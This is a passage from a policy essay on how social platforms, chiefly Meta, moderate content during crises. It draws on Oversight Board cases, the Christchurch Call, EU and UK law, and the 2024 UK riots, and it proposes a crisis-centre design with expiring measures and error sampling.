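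Meta's software flagged the original as possible misinformation, temporarily ranked it lower in feeds outside the United States, and put it in a queue for the independent fact-checkers Meta works with. The Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants* explains that the queue was too long for them to reach it. Posts leave the queue after seven days. Fact-checkers had already rated similar videos false, but Meta applies a rating only to identical or nearly identical copies, and the added song made this version too different.

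When the Board announced the case, it said that fact-checkers had chosen not to rate the video. Rappler (2025), a Philippine news outlet that fact-checks for Meta, called this untrue and pointed out that it and two other organisations had rated versions of the video. The Board's final decision attributes the missing rating to the volume of posts.

Meta could have helped the fact-checkers by treating the arrest as what it calls a Trending Event, for which it gives them a filtered list of related posts. It also decided against a warning label, partly because the country's midterm elections were two months away, which left time for others to correct the video. The Board thought the arrest of a former head of state was a critical event in itself. It agreed that the post should stay up, but with a label.

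A reviewer looked at the reshared post on appeal and left it up. That was correct under the removal rules, but only Meta's in-house policy teams can add this label, and nobody had escalated the post to them.

The Board recommended a separate queue for posts that resemble ones fact-checkers have already rated. This would be a good use of fact-checkers' time, because recognising a new version of a known fake takes much less work than investigating a new claim.

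The second video was posted on the third day of the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. A Facebook page that claimed to be a news source shared the AI-made video of ruined buildings as live footage from the Israeli city of Haifa. It got more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it nine times, but Meta's software did not rank it high enough for a person to review. It also entered the fact-checkers' queue, but they did not get to it either.

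This time Meta had activated its crisis tools. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, the protocol covered both Israel and Iran, and Meta had declared the war a Trending Event. But Meta told the Board that the protocol had not changed its automated moderation, which used the same models and thresholds as before.

Leaving the thresholds alone may have been sensible, since lower ones could have led to the removal of genuine footage of the war. The failure was that a widely viewed war video with nine reports had no way to reach someone who could label it. Checking the page that posted the video might also have been quicker than proving the video was fake. When the Board asked about the people behind the page, Meta found that they had broken its rules on spam and fake identities. It disabled three accounts, which removed both the page and the video.

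Meta had taken into account that no outside partner had warned it about the video. The Board objected that many partners were finding Meta less responsive, partly because the company had cut its internal teams. The response times Meta published for 2024 were less worrying. In March 2026, the Board asked for a crisis measure that would fund Meta's own staff to search for dangerous falsehoods without waiting for a partner's warning.

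Meta replied in May that its existing processes already covered this. Before critical events, for example, its experts prepare lists of false claims that could cause harm. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, Mansour, who co-chairs the Board, answered on its behalf that Meta also needs a response for crises it can't predict. Nobody could have listed the false name of the Southport attacker in advance. When the Board ruled, WITNESS, a human rights group that works on video evidence, said the same failures were recurring in the conflict then under way in the region.

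### What other crisis systems offer

In March 2019, a gunman livestreamed part of his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, where he killed 51 people. Users uploaded copies faster than platforms could remove them. New Zealand and France responded with the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments by governments and companies that includes working together in such emergencies. A foundation took it over in 2024.

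Technology companies also agreed on a Content Incident Protocol through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. It applies when an attacker or accomplice has filmed a killing or attempted killing and the footage is spreading on members' services. The companies then share hashes of the footage so that each can find copies.

Such a narrow condition leaves little to argue about, so companies can act quickly. But it would not have covered Southport, where the danger came from a rumour. Sharing hashes can also spread one company's mistake to the others and remove news reports containing the footage from several platforms at once.

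The EU's Digital Services Act has two crisis mechanisms. Under Article 36, the European Commission can require the largest platforms to respond to a serious threat to public security or public health, if a board of national regulators recommends it. Each platform must assess how its service contributes to the threat, choose proportionate measures and report back. The requirement can last three months and be extended by up to three more. Unrest as brief as the UK's nine-day riots could be over before the Commission decided.

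Article 48 provides for voluntary protocols that platforms and authorities draw up before a crisis. These must set out who does what, when the measures start and end, how the participants will protect fundamental rights, and how they will report publicly afterwards. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Online Crisis Protocols* (2022) drew lessons for these protocols from earlier ones against violent extremism, and recommended ways to safeguard fundamental rights. Meta reports under the EU's disinformation code, which asks companies to publish information during crises.

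In the UK, the Online Safety Act's main duties were not yet in force during the riots, so Ofcom could only urge platforms to act, which it did in an open letter on 7 August 2024. In June 2025 it proposed that certain services prepare a crisis protocol and analyse their response after a crisis.

After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, TikTok set up a command centre and added moderators who spoke Arabic and Hebrew, Meta opened an operations centre with fluent speakers of both languages, and X put a leadership group from across the company in charge. The companies published counts of the posts they acted on, but those counts don't show how many decisions were wrong, so they can't show which arrangement worked best.

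### Open early, act cautiously

Meta's worry about flexibility is easier to address if a platform separates opening a centre from using emergency powers. The centre would open automatically when fixed criteria were met, but this would only mean that a team starts looking at the situation. The team would still need a reason to change a threshold or introduce a new ban.

False alarms would take little staff time for a large platform. Suppose each opening takes 30 people away from other work for three eight-hour days, or 720 hours in total. If the centre opened 40 times a year and 30 of those were false alarms, the platform would waste 21,600 hours, about as much as 11 full-time reviewers work in a year. Meta had roughly 15,000 reviewers in 2021.

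The centre might open when any two of these things happen in one country within 48 hours:

- an attack kills or injures several people
- police or another credible source warn of a false claim about who was responsible
- a crowd attacks people or buildings because of religion, ethnicity or immigration status
- after violence has begun, posts give times and places for more of it

These criteria fit the UK riots partly because they are based on those riots. Before relying on them, a platform should test them on several years of events, including tense weeks when nothing happened. They would have missed Duterte's arrest because it involved no attack. In that case, moving related posts to the front of the fact-checkers' queue would have been better than opening a full centre.

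The centre should agree a staff rota in advance and include people who know the country and its languages. Staff need the authority to add labels, grant exceptions and restore posts as well as remove them. One of their first jobs is to tell ordinary reviewers what a new rumour or hashtag means. They also need their own queue, and the software should add every reported post that seems to call for an attack to it, even if few people have seen the post.

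The head of the centre could raise or lower a threshold for one rule, in one language and country. The change would lapse after seven days unless somebody renewed it in writing. Every day, reviewers would check a random sample of the software's removals under the new threshold. Suppose one removal in ten was wrong before the change, and reviewers now find 80 mistakes in a sample of 400. The true error rate is probably between 16% and 24%, so the change has made removals less accurate. The head would then have to reverse it or explain why the violations it catches are worth the extra mistakes.

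A second sample should cover user reports that software has closed without a person seeing them. All three UK posts were among those.

Emergency powers should let a platform loosen rules as well as tighten them. When an armed group takes over a city, residents may need to share its announcements to stay safe, even if the platform has banned the group. In a case about Syria, the Board asked Meta for a crisis measure that could suspend such a ban, or suspend the strikes people get for breaking it. Meta wrote in its report for the second half of 2025 that it was still studying the idea.

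When an entry in a matching bank suddenly produces many matches, Meta now pauses enforcement so that someone can review the entry, and ends enforcement permanently if nobody does so in time. This should prevent a repeat of the Colombian police cartoon mistake. But after an attack, a correct entry for the attacker's video will produce the same kind of spike. The centre should review such entries first, or the pause could let the video spread.

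Before the platform deletes footage of possible crimes, it should store a copy with the upload time and account details so that the evidence isn't lost. In a 2023 case about Armenian prisoners of war, the Board asked Meta for a protocol on preserving such material. A hostile government can use stored footage to identify protesters, so the platform should restrict access, set a deletion date and release copies only through a proper legal process.

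Every emergency measure should have an expiry date. When the war with Iran began in June 2025, Israel had been under Meta's protocol for 20 months. A measure needed for that long should go through the normal process for making rules. After closing the centre, the platform should publish when it opened, what it changed, the error rates from its samples and what governments asked for.

The next table applies this design to the UK riots.

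| Date in 2024 | What happened | What Meta did | What the design would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Police dispute the rumours at noon; a crowd attacks a mosque later | Had not yet activated the protocol | The centre opens at noon and sends reviewers guidance on the rumours |
| 31 July | The call to smash mosques and the toddler image appear | Software leaves both up | UK staff see the reports, remove the first post and assess the second |
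| 4 August | The image announcing the Newcastle protest appears | Software leaves it up | Staff decide on it six days before the protest |
| 6 August | The riots are nearly over | Declares the UK a high-risk location | Any emergency measures from the first day are due for renewal |

The centre would have opened a week before Meta declared the UK a high-risk location. The call to smash mosques would almost certainly have been removed once a person saw it. The two images might have stayed up, because Meta's experts defended both even without time pressure. The centre would have needed staff who could recognise anti-Muslim imagery and had the authority to overrule the usual reading of the guidance.

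Removing three posts with so few views would hardly have affected the riots. Users shared one false post about the attacker more than six million times, so the centre should have concentrated on that rumour on the first day.

### Emergency powers can do harm

Governments have the strongest motive to pressure platforms during an emergency, and they may want to suppress embarrassing footage as well as incitement. Meta's *Human rights report* (2026) notes that government requests to restrict content have been increasing. In special circumstances, the UK's Online Safety Act lets a minister direct Ofcom to make platforms explain publicly how they are responding to a threat. This power is much milder than ordering removals, but a platform might still remove lawful posts so that it has some action to report.

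The danger is greatest when the government is a party to the dispute. In 2025 Meta used its protocol during youth-led protests in Madagascar and Serbia. Depending on the country, a post giving a time and place might be a call to riot or the only way to organise peaceful opposition. If police attack a peaceful march, a careless reviewer could treat the organisers' next announcement as incitement because it follows violence. Reviewers should therefore never remove a post only because it gives a time and place. The centre should also log every government request and judge the post by the same rules as one reported by an ordinary user.

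A second objection is that staff under pressure will improvise rules that users can't see. Meta's temporary ban on calls to bring weapons anywhere in the UK was reasonable, but people can follow such a rule only if they know about it. Meta's argument against publishing its protocol as a policy doesn't apply to temporary bans, because they tell users what they may post. A platform can announce a ban and its end date but keep its search keywords private, since publishing them would help people evade detection.

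Emergency rules can also outlast their purpose or affect one side unfairly. Meta has heavier penalties for public figures who break its rules during civil unrest, a policy it linked to the Board's guidance. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts of public figures during civil unrest*, the company decided in July 2024 to review the affected accounts periodically so that voters could hear from candidates. It would have been better to set a review date at the start.

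The hardest objection to answer is that some countries will get a well-staffed centre and others almost nothing. Sissons and Isaac (2021), in *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk*, describe how Meta reviews every six months which countries face the highest risk of violence. These reviews let the company hire people before a crisis, but they work best where danger builds slowly. In Southport, by contrast, a riot broke out a day after the stabbings.

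In 2025 Meta also used its protocol outside rich countries, including in Indonesia, Kashmir and the Democratic Republic of Congo. But this doesn't show how quickly it acted or how many reviewers it assigned. During the war in June 2025, it had fact-checkers in Israel but none in Iran. Its outside partners flagged posts in more than 20 countries and regions that year, whereas Meta had earlier described a network reporting from more than 90 countries. The two figures may measure different things, but Meta should explain the difference.

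Published criteria would make unequal treatment easier to spot, because anyone could check whether and when a centre opened for each event that met them. But a platform with only two reviewers who speak a language still can't run a centre in that language around the clock. It needs to find and train more people before the next emergency, even if that means sharing them with other platforms.
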